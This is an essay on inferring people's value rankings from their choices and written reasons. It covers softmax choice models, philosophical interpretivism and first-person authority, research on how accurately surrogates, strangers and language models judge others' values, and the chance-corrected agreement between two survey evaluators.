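A recent example is the work of Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives* (this is Richard Lewis, not the philosopher David Lewis). Their participants repeatedly chose between two ways of paying themselves and another player, who had no say. Each of the four payoffs was a random whole number from 1 to 5, which makes 625 possible games. The researchers gave each chooser a utility function, with weights for the chooser's own payoff, the other player's payoff, being behind and being ahead. They then assumed that the chance of picking option A over option B follows the softmax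 rule:

p(A) = e^(U(A)/τ) / (e^(U(A)/τ) + e^(U(B)/τ))

Here U is the utility of an option, and τ, the "temperature", sets how random the choices are. When τ is low, the chooser nearly always takes the option with the higher utility, and when it is high, the choice is close to a coin toss.

Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.5 to her own payoff and 0.25 to the other player's, doesn't care about inequality, and has a temperature of 0.5. Option A pays her 3 and the other player 5, so its utility is 1.5 + 1.25 = 2.75. Option B pays her 4 and the other player 1, so its utility is 2.25. Under the rule, she has a 73 per cent chance of picking A, the generous option.

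If both weights are reversed, to −0.5 and −0.25, they describe a person who wants both players to end up with less. If her temperature is −0.5, every utility divided by the temperature comes out as before, and she also picks A 73 per cent of the time. Her choices would not distinguish her from the person with positive weights, however many games they played. The model excludes her because a footnote restricts the temperature to values between 0.02 and 4. A positive temperature means that people choose what they value more often than not, which lets the researchers interpret a generous choice as a sign of generosity. The rule also excludes the indifferent planner. Someone with a utility of zero for everything would pick each option half the time, so a consistent pattern has to reflect some preference.

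The assumption is quite safe in a game with two options and four small numbers, where there is little to misunderstand. It is less safe for a survey about energy policy. Armstrong and Mindermann note that rules of this kind fail when people make systematic mistakes, not just random ones. If Anke supports the market option every time because she can't face another committee, the rule will count each choice as further evidence that she likes what the market offers. Stanley and colleagues checked in simulations that their model recovers preferences they had set themselves, but the simulated choosers followed the softmax rule, so the check shows only that the calculation works if people choose this way.

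The survey methods also rely on assumptions, even with the written motivations that Liscio and colleagues use, because writing a motivation is itself behaviour that we have to interpret. Someone whose reasons were the opposite of Anke's, and who always wrote the opposite of her real reasons, would produce the same text as Anke. The motivations are informative only if we assume that people mostly mean what they write. That assumption is very likely true, but it doesn't come from the survey.

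### How people read one another

People constantly attribute wants and mistakes to each other, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that nobody could do this from observation alone, and conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity.

Stuart Armstrong turns this into a proposal in a forum post, *Humans interpreting humans*. Most people, including the people being described, accept for example that somebody who goes red, shouts at you and punches you in the face is probably angry with you, and that somebody who is drunk is worse at carrying out long-term plans. Armstrong explains this agreement by saying that humans all use much the same mental machinery to assess each other, and that they tend to assess others with the machinery they use on themselves. He therefore suggests the normative assumption that one human's model of another human's preferences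 and rationality is "informative of" that person's actual preferences and rationality.

Human evaluators are a good choice when no formula will do, because they know a great deal that the survey methods leave out. An evaluator who reads Anke's sentence about saving money won't consider whether she secretly likes waste. He knows that people skip what seems obvious, that "most by far" is stronger than "also", and that someone who writes to a council may want to sound responsible. Nobody has managed to write all of this down as a set of rules, but a researcher who compares a method with evaluators is at least comparing it with people who know it.

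However, outside judgements can be informative without being decisive. Armstrong places a person's preferences in her own mental models, such as a thought in which she compares being rich with being poor and favours one. Other people's judgements help to estimate what is in those models. The agreement he relies on also includes people's views of themselves, since the man who threw the punch would usually admit that he was angry. If shared machinery makes two evaluators credible about Anke, it also makes her credible about herself, so it gives no reason to side with the evaluators if she disagrees with them.

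People also only partly share a way of interpreting behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about gambles was the rational one, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. An evaluator's reading of Anke therefore partly reflects the evaluator's own culture and history.

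In a talk about the result, Armstrong describes a programmer whose clickbait filter removes something it shouldn't. The programmer says the item obviously isn't clickbait and corrects the filter. Armstrong says this puts the programmer's own values into the system, and that it "kind of works" because people's values are so similar. An evaluator who finds it obvious that a villager would care most about her energy bill may be doing the same thing. Evaluators need to share Anke's way of expressing herself to understand her. But if they also rely on sharing her priorities, they will misjudge residents whose priorities are unusual, and the reason to estimate individual rankings is that priorities differ.

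Expectations that many people share can also be wrong. Stanley and colleagues asked participants to predict other people's choices as well. The predictors initially expected others to dislike being behind more than being ahead, but the choosers' estimated weights showed the reverse. That comparison depends on the softmax rule, but anyone who accepts the rule has to accept that this widespread expectation was wrong.

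### The view that the best interpretation makes it so

Treating outside judgement as the standard requires a claim about what attitudes are, and several philosophers have made one. On their view, often called interpretivism, Anke ranks self-determination above cost-effectiveness if the best overall interpretation of her includes that ranking, and there is no further fact inside her that this interpretation could leave out.

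Donald Davidson developed the idea in "Radical Interpretation" and a companion paper, *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974). He imagines an interpreter who knows nothing of a speaker's language. The interpreter can't start with a detailed list of the speaker's beliefs, because learning them would require understanding what the speaker says. So the interpreter has to work out the meanings and the beliefs together. This is close to the problem of the planner and the reward, where two unknowns must also be inferred from the same evidence.

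Davidson's answer is the principle of charity, that we should interpret people as largely consistent and largely right about the world. On his view this is not a guess that might prove false, because a creature that came out as thoroughly irrational wouldn't have beliefs and desires at all. That gives an interpretivist a reason to reject the anti-rational row of the table. If a person were said to always do what she wanted least, nothing about her would make those preferences hers. Charity still allows for ordinary failures, such as picking the market option out of tiredness, and an interpreter has to decide when one has happened.

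David Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, sets a similar task. Given all the physical facts about a man called Karl, one must work out what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. The solution has to meet several constraints, including that Karl's beliefs and desires make sense of what he does. Lewis (1983) amends this in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, where, under a heading about Karl "and others of his kind", he says that he had stated the problem in an "unduly individualistic way". If the facts about other people belong in the evidence, then what Anke's sentence about waste reveals depends partly on what usually accompanies such sentences among people like her.

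In "True Believers", Daniel Dennett argues that to have beliefs and desires is to be something whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in great quantity by treating it as a rational agent. Suppose an acquaintance assumes that Anke puts self-determination first and so correctly predicts her view of a wind farm, her choice of supplier and her vote on the village hall, while the opposite assumption keeps failing. On Dennett's view, Anke then does put self-determination first, whatever she says about it.

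Interpretivism explains why outsiders can know what someone values, sometimes better than she does. It also provides the strongest argument for relying on evaluators because, if it is true, good interpreters do more than guess at something hidden.

### The distance between an ideal interpreter and two readers

But the interpreter in these theories is a device, not a real person. Lewis uses it to ask "how do the facts determine these facts?" and says explicitly that he is not describing a real-life task of finding out about Karl. On such a theory, Anke's ranking is correct because of everything about her that an interpretation has to fit, so a real reader's opinion doesn't become correct just because the reader is interpreting her.

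The survey's evaluators had little of that evidence, only six numbers and a few short texts for each participant. An ideal interpreter would also know how Anke reacts when the bill arrives, how she would choose if the saving were 5 euros or 500, and what she thought the residents' option would cost. The evaluators had to judge only values, but they couldn't do so without also judging what she believed about the cost.

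The evaluators often answered "I do not know", evidently because they noticed how little information they had. That answer makes sense only if there is something to know that the evaluator can't see, and there would be no such thing if the evaluators' judgement were what made the ranking correct.

Even the ideal interpreter might not reach a single answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the view that there can never be a uniquely correct way of determining what people mean and believe. Perhaps one interpretation of Anke puts self-determination first, another puts cost-effectiveness first and credits her with different beliefs about the options, and both fit everything she has ever done or would do. An interpretivist would then say that she has no definite ranking of the two. But if two evaluators disagree after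 reading a few lines, that doesn't show she lacks a definite ranking, because one more question to Anke might settle the disagreement.

### Whether judges who set the standard can be wrong

Someone could still drop the ideal and define "correct" in the test as whatever the actual evaluators decide. The evaluators would then be 100 per cent accurate by definition. Nothing Anke said in an interview or did later could count against them, and no one could test whether they were good evaluators.

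Another problem is that the survey's two evaluators often disagreed. Anke can't rank self-determination both above and below cost-effectiveness. One could count only the answers on which both evaluators agree, but then her ranking would depend on who the evaluators were. If a third joined and disagreed, she would lose a ranking she had the day before, although nothing about her had changed.

A defender can point out that some judgements do set the standard. At a village fair, the cake that the jury puts first is the winner, and a visitor who prefers another cake hasn't found an error. A program that predicts the jury's choices could be scored fairly against them. In the same way, a researcher can measure how well a method matches the evaluators.

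The comparison fails on consent. People who enter a cake in a competition accept that the jury decides, but Anke gave advice about energy policy and never agreed that two strangers would decide what mattered to her. The survey was also meant to estimate the participants' own preferences, and a program that predicts two readers' judgements may or may not do that.

### What Anke can do that an evaluator can't

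Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* gives a reason to think that nobody else could take over this role. Moran argues that people normally work out what they believe or intend by considering the matter itself, not by studying themselves. When someone asks Anke whether self-determination matters more to her than cost, she thinks about villages and bills, and answering is partly a way of making up her mind. She then has to stand by her answer or take it back. An evaluator can only describe her from outside. If she accepted merely on the word of two experts that she puts cost first, she would know a fact about herself but would not yet be endorsing that priority.

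But people can make up their minds and then not act accordingly. If Anke says that self-determination comes first but always takes the cheaper offer, an outsider may reasonably doubt that it comes first for her. Moran's argument allows for this, since he doesn't claim that people are infallible. How much her choices count against her statement depends on which account of valuing the researcher adopts.

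Crispin Wright describes the authority as a default, meaning that we accept what people say about their own attitudes unless we have a particular reason not to. On Wright's view, we do this because accepting their word by default is part of treating them as having attitudes at all, not because they have a good record of being right about themselves. We could then set aside Anke's answer because she was joking, had misunderstood the question, or behaved in a way that made no sense if her answer was true. A few lines in a text box will rarely provide a reason of that kind.

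An interpretivist can agree with most of this. Davidson defended a presumption that speakers know what they mean and believe, and any good interpreter would listen to what Anke says about her priorities. The survey's participants had not stated their priorities, so the evaluators weren't overruling anyone, and their answers are acceptable as estimates. But the evaluators lacked the participants' own statements, the one piece of evidence that, on Wright's view, would stand unless there was a reason to reject it.

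### What happens when the judges are idealised

The natural repair is to call a ranking correct if a fully informed and careful interpreter would arrive at it. Real evaluators can then be mistaken, so testing them makes sense again. But the definition is circular if "fully informed" just means "informed enough to get Anke's ranking right". The term needs a separate definition, such as knowing everything she has done and would do, including how she would answer questions.

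The argument makes a better-informed interpreter's verdict the standard, not that of the two evaluators, as was intended. Their verdict is therefore only evidence, and it counts only as far as it is likely to match the interpreter's. Knowing about values and about the survey may well make the evaluators better than most people at reading the texts, but somebody has to show how close this brings them to the interpreter's verdict.

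A researcher can start without an ideal interpreter. The evaluators could judge Anke from her points and her text, then interview her for an hour, including about offers that set cost against control, and judge again. If they often change their answers, they no longer accept what they concluded from the text alone. If they rarely do, that is some support for using the text. But evaluators may be slow to give up an answer they have committed to, so a second group who see only the interview would make a better comparison.

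## Choosing evaluators: how well outsiders judge other people's values

Researchers can compare an evaluator's judgments with the participant's own answers, though not with those of an ideal interpreter. Psychologists, doctors and computer scientists have asked many people about their own values, wishes or feelings, then had somebody else guess the answers. The guessers range from spouses to strangers who read a single social media post.

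People can also be wrong about their own values, but if outsiders' judgments often differ from a person's answers, a researcher who relies on outsiders needs a reason to believe them over the person.

### Friends rating a person's values

There was reason to expect even friends to judge a person's values badly. Dobewall's (2013) doctoral thesis, *Human values and subjective well-being*, reports that some psychologists considered values too private or too subjective for others to judge. Values can also be hard to infer from what people do, because the same value can show up in many kinds of behaviour and a single act can express several values.

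*A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five* (Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues, 2014) compared people's ratings of their own values with ratings by others who knew them well. It used four broad groups of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory: concern for others, personal success and power, openness to change, and conservation (tradition, conformity and security). The median correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.47, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness, it was 0.51. So people who knew someone well judged that person's values about as accurately as their personality.

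Some of the shortfall comes from the questionnaires. A person who fills in the same questionnaire twice gives slightly different answers, and this noise lowers the questionnaire's correlation with any other measure. Researchers correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two questionnaires' reliabilities. The correction raises 0.47 to 0.65, which implies reliabilities of roughly 0.72. The corrected figure is the better estimate of how much friends know, but it overstates how well evaluators will do, because their actual answers contain the noise.

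A correlation of 0.47 measures how closely friends' ratings follow the differences between people on one value at a time, not how often friends are right. An evaluator has to compare two values within one person. A friend may correctly report that Anke cares more than most villagers about both self-determination and thrift. Those reports would raise the correlations, but we still wouldn't know which value she puts first.

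To get from one to the other, take the difference between Anke's own ratings of the two values, and the same difference in her friend's ratings. If the two values are unrelated, and the friend's errors about one don't carry over to the other, the differences also correlate at 0.47. Suppose further that the differences follow a bell curve and that half of all people rank each value first. The chance that the friend gets Anke's order right is then

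1/2 + arcsin(0.47)/π ≈ 0.66

Friends would correctly judge which of two values matters more to a person about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. With the corrected correlation of 0.65, they would be right 73 per cent of the time. These are rough conversions, and friends will do better when the two values differ widely in importance to the person and worse when they are close.

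The result also depends on which values the friend judges. In *Value structure and priorities*, a study with 422 participants, the corrected correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.78 across 19 narrower values, or from 59 to 78 per cent using the same conversion. A test that happens to include the harder values could make good evaluators look poor.

### Relatives predicting treatment wishes

A test from medicine is closer to what the survey's evaluators did. In most US states, a relative decides for a patient who can't, and is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. To see whether relatives can do this, researchers ask a patient who can still answer what they would want in a hypothetical situation. For example, they ask whether doctors should try to restart the patient's heart if it stops after a stroke has left the patient in a coma. The relative then predicts the patient's answer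 without having heard it.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates (the people deciding for patients) predict patients' treatment choices. The studies covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Those whom the patient had chosen did no better than the legal next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment didn't improve accuracy either. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a similar median of 71 per cent, with half of the results between 64 and 75 per cent.

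It is surprising that discussing the patient's preferences made no difference, and two small studies in the later review found that it helped. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs, surrogates who listened to the patient discuss values with a researcher predicted better than those who didn't. Hearing someone explain what matters to them just before making the prediction may be more useful than partly remembering an earlier conversation about ventilators, but two studies of this size aren't enough to establish that.

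More discussion may also make people readier to answer without making them more accurate. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that the only effect of discussing end-of-life wishes is to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. Evaluators given more background might also say this less often, and because the survey's test leaves out "I do not know" answers, the researchers would then count more guesses.

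Doctors know more about treatments than relatives do, but Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report that several studies found doctors even less accurate than relatives at predicting what patients want. Like the doctors, the survey's evaluators knew the subject but not the person. Their one advantage was that they could read what the participant had written about the decision.

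### Strangers reading text

Most studies that compare readers' judgments with the writer's own concern emotions, which are easier to ask about than values. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 social media users submit 729 of their own posts and mark each one as neutral or as expressing one or more of 27 emotions. Six strangers then read each post and marked the emotions they thought the writer had expressed. Three of the six shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these.

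Li and colleagues scored the readers with F1, which combines the share of the emotions a reader named that were also the author's with the share of the author's emotions that the reader named. A perfect score is 1. Readers with a similar background scored 0.32 and the others 0.28. Readers did well when the post named the feeling, as with "happy" or "thank you", but badly when it gave few clues, as with a post introducing a pet dove, which its author had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. Some authors also chose "neutral" for posts full of emotional words.

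Explicit words can mislead readers too. Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, had 179 people write to a customer-service chatbot that was secretly a human. The participants later labelled their own emotions in their first conversation, and three outsiders labelled the same emotions. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.61 among the outsiders but averaged only 0.21 between the outsiders and the participants.

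Gratitude shows how this can happen. The outsiders agreed almost perfectly on which messages expressed it (0.96), probably because those messages contained phrases such as "thank you". But of the cases where an outsider or the participant marked gratitude, both marked it in only 28 per cent, and only the outsider marked it in 56 per cent. Presumably many customers were just being polite. Anke's "no money gets wasted" could also be politeness, towards a council, and two evaluators could easily agree on what it shows and both be wrong.

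How the researcher collects the person's own answer also affects the comparison. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compares speakers' ratings of their own emotions with observers' ratings in two collections of recordings. The first has 273 unscripted monologues, which the speakers rated right after talking. Speakers and observers agreed moderately on how positive the feeling was (0.35 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match) and not at all on how excited or calm the speaker was (−0.18). The second has acted conversations, which the actors rated after watching themselves on video. Agreement there was 0.78 on how positive the feeling was and 0.56 on how excited or calm the speaker was.

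El-Tawil and colleagues attribute the better match to how the actors rated themselves, though acted emotions may also be easier to read. An actor watching the video sees what the observers see. If a researcher showed Anke her sentence about waste and then asked how she ranks the two values, she too would partly be interpreting her own text. She might agree with the evaluators more often, but they would know no more about what she had in mind when she filled in the survey.

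These scores are for judging emotions, not values, so none of them can serve as an estimate for the energy survey. An emotion may last only a minute, and the person feeling it can usually report it well, whereas Anke may never have ranked her values. The participants' written motivations should also be more informative than chatbot messages, because participants wrote them to explain their choices, while people don't write to a chatbot to explain their feelings. Naming several emotions from a list of 28 is also harder than choosing between two values.

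The reader's position does carry over. In each case, a stranger reads a short text without knowing the background and has to decide whether a conventional phrase means what it appears to mean. In the customer-service study, outsiders shared an interpretation that the writer often rejected, and the same can happen when evaluators judge values.

*Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) examined how much readers agree on the values expressed in text. In the study, 1,079 Americans each read 30 posts from a pool of 5,211 and rated how strongly each post expressed Schwartz's 19 values, from 0 to 6. Readers first had to complete a training exercise and pass a short test. Even so, the average correlation between two readers' orderings of the values in the same post was only 0.20. The paper describes this as a conservative measure, because most ratings are 0 and changing a single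 rating can move many values up or down the order. Readers disagreed most about humility, caring and dependability.

The study shows that people who have learned the same definitions can find quite different values in the same few lines. Nobody asked the writers about their own values, so the study can't compare the readers' answers with theirs. To judge the survey's evaluators, we would need to know how often strangers rank two of a writer's values the way the writer does, and none of these studies measured that.

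### Language models as readers

A language model can read thousands of motivations cheaply, so researchers have also tried models as judges. Li and colleagues gave the same posts to five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and took the majority answer. The models scored 0.40, against 0.32 for the better group of human readers. The models identified half of the emotions that the posts' writers had marked, while those readers identified 29 per cent. Both were right equally often about the emotions they named. Telling the models the writer's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

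The result was less favourable for values. Epstein and colleagues found that, without further training, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.17 with individual readers' ratings, slightly below the 0.20 between two readers. After they trained it on 600 posts whose readers had mostly agreed, the correlation rose to 0.29. A version that adjusted the predictions to each reader using 25 of that reader's earlier ratings reached 0.33.

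The two studies used different criteria, so their results don't conflict. Li and colleagues compared the models with the people who wrote the posts, while Epstein and colleagues compared the models with people who read the posts. A model that learns to predict readers has learned how a text comes across to them. For the energy survey, such a model could stand in for the two evaluators, but we still wouldn't know how often either evaluator was right about the participants.

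El-Tawil and colleagues compared ratings by gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, with speakers' own ratings of their monologues. Without special training, the model's match with the speakers was 0.34 for how positive the feeling was, about equal to the best model the researchers had trained for the task, and close to zero for excitement. The match for positive feeling rose to 0.8 on passages that seemed to matter personally to the speaker, but the model had almost no success on passages that seemed unimportant. The same model had also rated how much each passage mattered, and the researchers checked only a tenth of those ratings for obvious errors, so the result is only tentative support for using evaluators on issues that participants care about.

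These results are already dated as a measure of what models can do, because the models in the first two studies come from 2024 and gpt-oss-20B was small even for 2025. A stronger model would probably pick up more of what a motivation implies. But if Anke never wrote down how she weighs cost against control, even a stronger model can only guess from what people like her usually think.

### Judges who assume that others are like them

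People also fill such gaps with their own views. Psychologists call this assumed similarity, and measure it by checking whether people who rate themselves high on a characteristic also rate others high on it. In *Trait-Specificity Versus Global Positivity*, Thielmann, Rau and Locke (2023) had participants in two studies (2,287 and 3,563 people) rate ten strangers each. They used ten because hardly anyone resembles ten strangers at once, so a match between someone's self-rating and their average rating of the strangers is unlikely to reflect true similarity.

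Earlier research had found the effect mostly in traits closely tied to values. The correlation was 0.42 for honesty and humility, 0.29 for openness to experience, and at most 0.12 for the other four traits in the same questionnaire. Some of this arises because kind people judge everyone kindly. When Thielmann and colleagues removed that general tendency, the effect shrank considerably but didn't disappear, and it remained strongest for the traits tied to values. In the first study, it was meaningfully large on only one of the two questionnaires participants used to describe themselves.

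Judges don't use themselves as a guide for every trait that is hard to observe, which suggests that they don't do it simply because they lack information. Thielmann and colleagues discuss another explanation, that people want others to share their values. If that is right, evaluators are more likely to project when judging values than when judging, say, how anxious somebody is.

Some direct evidence comes from Epstein and colleagues' data on readers of posts. For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly a reader held the value helped predict whether they would find it in a post. These included independence in thought and in action, which are close to the survey's self-determination. Knowing the person well doesn't remove the problem. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life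 decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. They mostly predicted that their partner would decide as they would. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* concludes that surrogates want to respect their partner's wishes but can't entirely set aside their own.

Assumed similarity can make a judge look accurate. Suppose that 60 per cent of villagers rank self-determination above cost-effectiveness. An evaluator who shares that ranking and attributes it to everyone is right 60 per cent of the time, while one who does the same with the opposite ranking is right 40 per cent of the time. The first looks better, although neither has learned anything from the villagers. Assumed similarity may also have raised the figures for friends and couples. They tend to resemble each other, so someone who describes his own values can also describe his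 friend's fairly well.

A researcher can test whether evaluators project their own values onto participants by asking each evaluator to rank the values before the work starts. If an evaluator is right much more often about participants who share that ranking than about those who don't, projection is a likely reason.

### Judges who know what most people value

An evaluator can also score well by knowing what most people prefer. Suppose 70 of 100 villagers rank self-determination above cost-effectiveness. An evaluator who answers "self-determination" every time, without reading anything, is right about 70 of them. He would give the same answer for Anke as for a neighbour with the opposite ranking, so his answer gives no information about either of them as an individual.

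Now take a friend of each villager, whose impressions correlate with the villager's own at 0.47, as in the study by Dobewall and colleagues. If the friends answer "self-determination" for 70 villagers and "cost-effectiveness" for 30, the bell-curve calculation gives roughly this result:

| | Right about the 70 who put self-determination first | Right about the 30 who put cost-effectiveness first | Accuracy |
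|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "self-determination" | 70 | 0 | 70% |
| Friends | 55 | 15 | 70% |

The accuracy is the same, but the friends recognise half of the villagers in the minority and the other evaluator recognises none. To see the difference, one can work out the percentage right within each group and average the two. The friends then get about 65 per cent and the fixed answer gets 50. (Friends who knew the 70/30 split could also use it, by answering "cost-effectiveness" only when they were fairly sure, and would then reach about 73 per cent accuracy.)

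In a 2007 medical paper, Shalowitz and colleagues derived a simple rule from opinion surveys of the American public. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that otherwise they don't. The rule uses no information about the individual patient. In the scenarios where the researchers could compare it with surrogates, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 per cent. These scenarios were probably easier than most, which would explain why the surrogates did better than the 68 per cent in the earlier review.

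Equal scores don't prove that the surrogates were relying on the same general knowledge. Like the friends in the table, they may have recognised some of the unusual patients and made mistakes about some of the typical ones. One needs the full counts to find out, and Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (the same main title as the 2006 review), printed theirs. They asked 200 emergency patients, and the person accompanying each of them, to choose between treatments for an imagined stroke. One of the options was always tPA, the standard drug for dissolving clots. From their counts one can work out how well somebody would have done by always predicting tPA:

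| Alternative to tPA | Surrogates right | Always predicting tPA | Patients who chose the alternative | Of these, surrogates recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% | 19 | 2 |
| Ordinary clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% | 43 | 9 |
| Trial that shifts patients to the better arm | 49% | 42% | 116 | 57 |

Over all four choices, the surrogates were right 76.5 per cent of the time, and always predicting tPA would have been right 77 per cent of the time. In the first row they were right 96 per cent of the time, but they recognised only one of the five patients who would have refused the drug. In the last row, where the patients were more evenly divided, the surrogates did no better than chance, yet they rated their certainty at 7.5 out of 10, only a little below the 8.4 they gave in the first. Bryant and colleagues conclude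 that surrogates predict standard treatment decisions well. The percentages support this, but any informed stranger would have done about as well by predicting tPA.

*Value structure and priorities* found that the average order of values in the informants' reports differed only slightly from the order in the self-reports. Shuffling the informants' reports among the people they described would leave that average order unchanged, so this finding shows that informants know what people in general value. The correlations are better evidence about individuals, because an informant who gave everybody the same ratings would contribute nothing to them.

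For some purposes, knowing the typical person is enough. A council that only wants to know which value most residents put first would get the right answer from the evaluator who always says "self-determination". But he would also report that all 100 residents put it first, and a program that discussed the result with each resident would be wrong about 30 of them.

Nobody knows how people split on any pair of values in the energy survey. A new test could first ask a sample of participants, then use mainly pairs on which they divide fairly evenly. Giving the same answer for everyone would then do little better than chance. If the split is uneven, the researcher should report the accuracy of that fixed answer alongside the evaluators' accuracy.

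### Four conditions for an accurate judgement

The psychologist David Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model breaks an accurate judgement of another person into four steps. The person has to do something relevant to the characteristic being judged, the behaviour has to be available to the judge, the judge has to notice it, and the judge has to use it well. If any step fails, the judge can be right only by luck or through the kind of general knowledge just described. Funder developed the model for personality, but it applies equally well to values and helps show which problems a better choice of evaluators can solve.

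**Relevant behaviour.** Anke never had to choose between more say and a lower bill, so her answers may not reveal which she ranks higher. No evaluator, however skilled, can make up for that. The researcher has to change the survey, preferably before paying evaluators, for instance by adding an option that gives residents control at a stated extra cost.

Besides the points and the motivations, the survey's evaluators could have seen the participant's answers about concerns. A recorded conversation would give them much more information, and the small study in which surrogates listened to patients discussing their values gives some reason to think it would help. Evaluators shouldn't see how other participants ranked the values unless the researcher wants them to use the average, because seeing those rankings could make their answers more accurate but less about the individual.

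A friend or relative has seen far more of Anke than any survey can show. Recruiting one for each of 876 participants would be impractical, and some participants would object, but a researcher could do it for fifty. If the friends and relatives matched the participants' own rankings much more often than the trained evaluators did, the evaluators would be missing something the friends and relatives know. If neither group matched those rankings well, the participants may have no settled ranking, or the questions may be unclear.

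Knowing the topic helps evaluators interpret what a person says. Someone who knows the survey will read Anke's sentence together with the title of the option she was supporting, while someone who doesn't may notice only the word "cheaper". The evidence from doctors suggests that knowing the topic can't replace knowing the person, but topic knowledge is easy to provide, and an hour with the survey materials may be enough.

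More evaluators also help with this step, since one may notice what another overlooks. If each is right 66 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 73 per cent of the time with three evaluators and 78 per cent with five. Epstein and colleagues found a similar gain among readers, whose correlation rose from 0.20 with one other reader to 0.26 with the average of all the others. But these averages describe how a text comes across to readers. In the customer-service study, where outsiders agreed with one another much more than with the participants, extra readers would mostly have repeated the shared mistakes. When two evaluators disagree, there is no majority. A third would settle most of those cases, though the researcher should still record the disagreement.

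An evaluator's background matters most when they use what they have noticed to judge a person's values. In the study by Li and colleagues, readers who shared the author's age group, gender and race did a little better, but the gain from 0.28 to 0.32 is too small to justify matching every participant with a similar evaluator. For the energy survey, it would make more sense to include somebody from a Frisian village and somebody who struggles with energy bills, because they would know what a remark about landscape or cost usually means there. But they might assume that other villagers share their priorities, so the researcher should choose evaluators who rank the values differently from one another.

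The instructions evaluators receive also affect how well they predict. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates thought more about the patient's well-being than about what the patient would have wanted. It also cites a review in which relatives predicted better when researchers had explicitly told them to decide as the patient would. An evaluator can unknowingly do the same as those surrogates and answer "cost-effectiveness" because a household like Anke's would be better off watching its bills. The form should therefore ask which value this participant would put first, in this decision and at a stated cost. Evaluators should also practise on a few participants whose own answers they can see afterwards.

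## What agreement between evaluators shows about their accuracy

Liscio and colleagues didn't have the participants' own rankings, so they could count how often the two evaluators gave the same answer but not how often they were right. Of the 1,047 answers, 281 were "I do not know". In 269 cases, both evaluators ranked the same pair of values for the same participant, and they agreed in 122 of them (45.35 per cent).

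The 269 shared pairs account for 538 of the 766 answers. The other 228 concern pairs that only one evaluator ranked, because the other either never judged the pair or answered "I do not know". If one evaluator was confident and the other couldn't tell, the pair counts as neither agreement nor disagreement, so the 45 per cent may leave out some cases in which they saw the evidence differently.

### How much agreement chance would produce

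Cohen's kappa, which Kaptein also used for the annotators, compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

To get pₑ, one multiplies the two evaluators' rates for each answer and adds up the products. If one evaluator says "equal" for 10 per cent of the pairs and the other for 50 per cent, they will both say it for about 5 per cent, even if neither has read the pairs.

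The survey papers report a kappa of 0.247 but not the rates. Putting 0.247 and 0.4535 into the formula gives a chance agreement of about 0.27, which is surprisingly low. If two evaluators use three answers at the same rates, chance agreement is the sum of three squares, and that can't be less than one third. So if the researchers calculated kappa over the three substantive answers, the evaluators must have used those answers at different rates. For example:

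| | First value higher | Second value higher | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Evaluator B | 25% | 25% | 50% |

These invented rates give a chance agreement of 27.5 per cent and a kappa of 0.246, almost exactly the published figure. With these rates, B would say "equal" while A put one value first on at least 40 per cent of the pairs, or nearly three quarters of their disagreements. The two evaluators might understand most participants similarly and differ mainly in how big a difference they need to see before ranking one value higher. Clearer instructions could fix that. The real rates may differ in some other way, and a table of how often each combination of answers occurred would show whether they do.

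The kappa is also only an estimate from 269 pairs. Its approximate standard error is √(pₒ(1 − pₒ)/n) / (1 − pₑ), or 0.042, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.17 to 0.33. The interval should probably be a little wider, because the evaluators judged up to four pairs per participant, and someone whose text is confusing on one pair is likely to be confusing on the others.

Liscio and colleagues call this "fair" agreement. The label comes from a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is fair and 0 to 0.20 is slight. The interval covers parts of both ranges, and Landis and Koch described the divisions as arbitrary. The label also doesn't indicate accuracy, because two evaluators who always put the most frequently mentioned value first would have a kappa of 1 however often they were wrong.

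### An upper limit on accuracy

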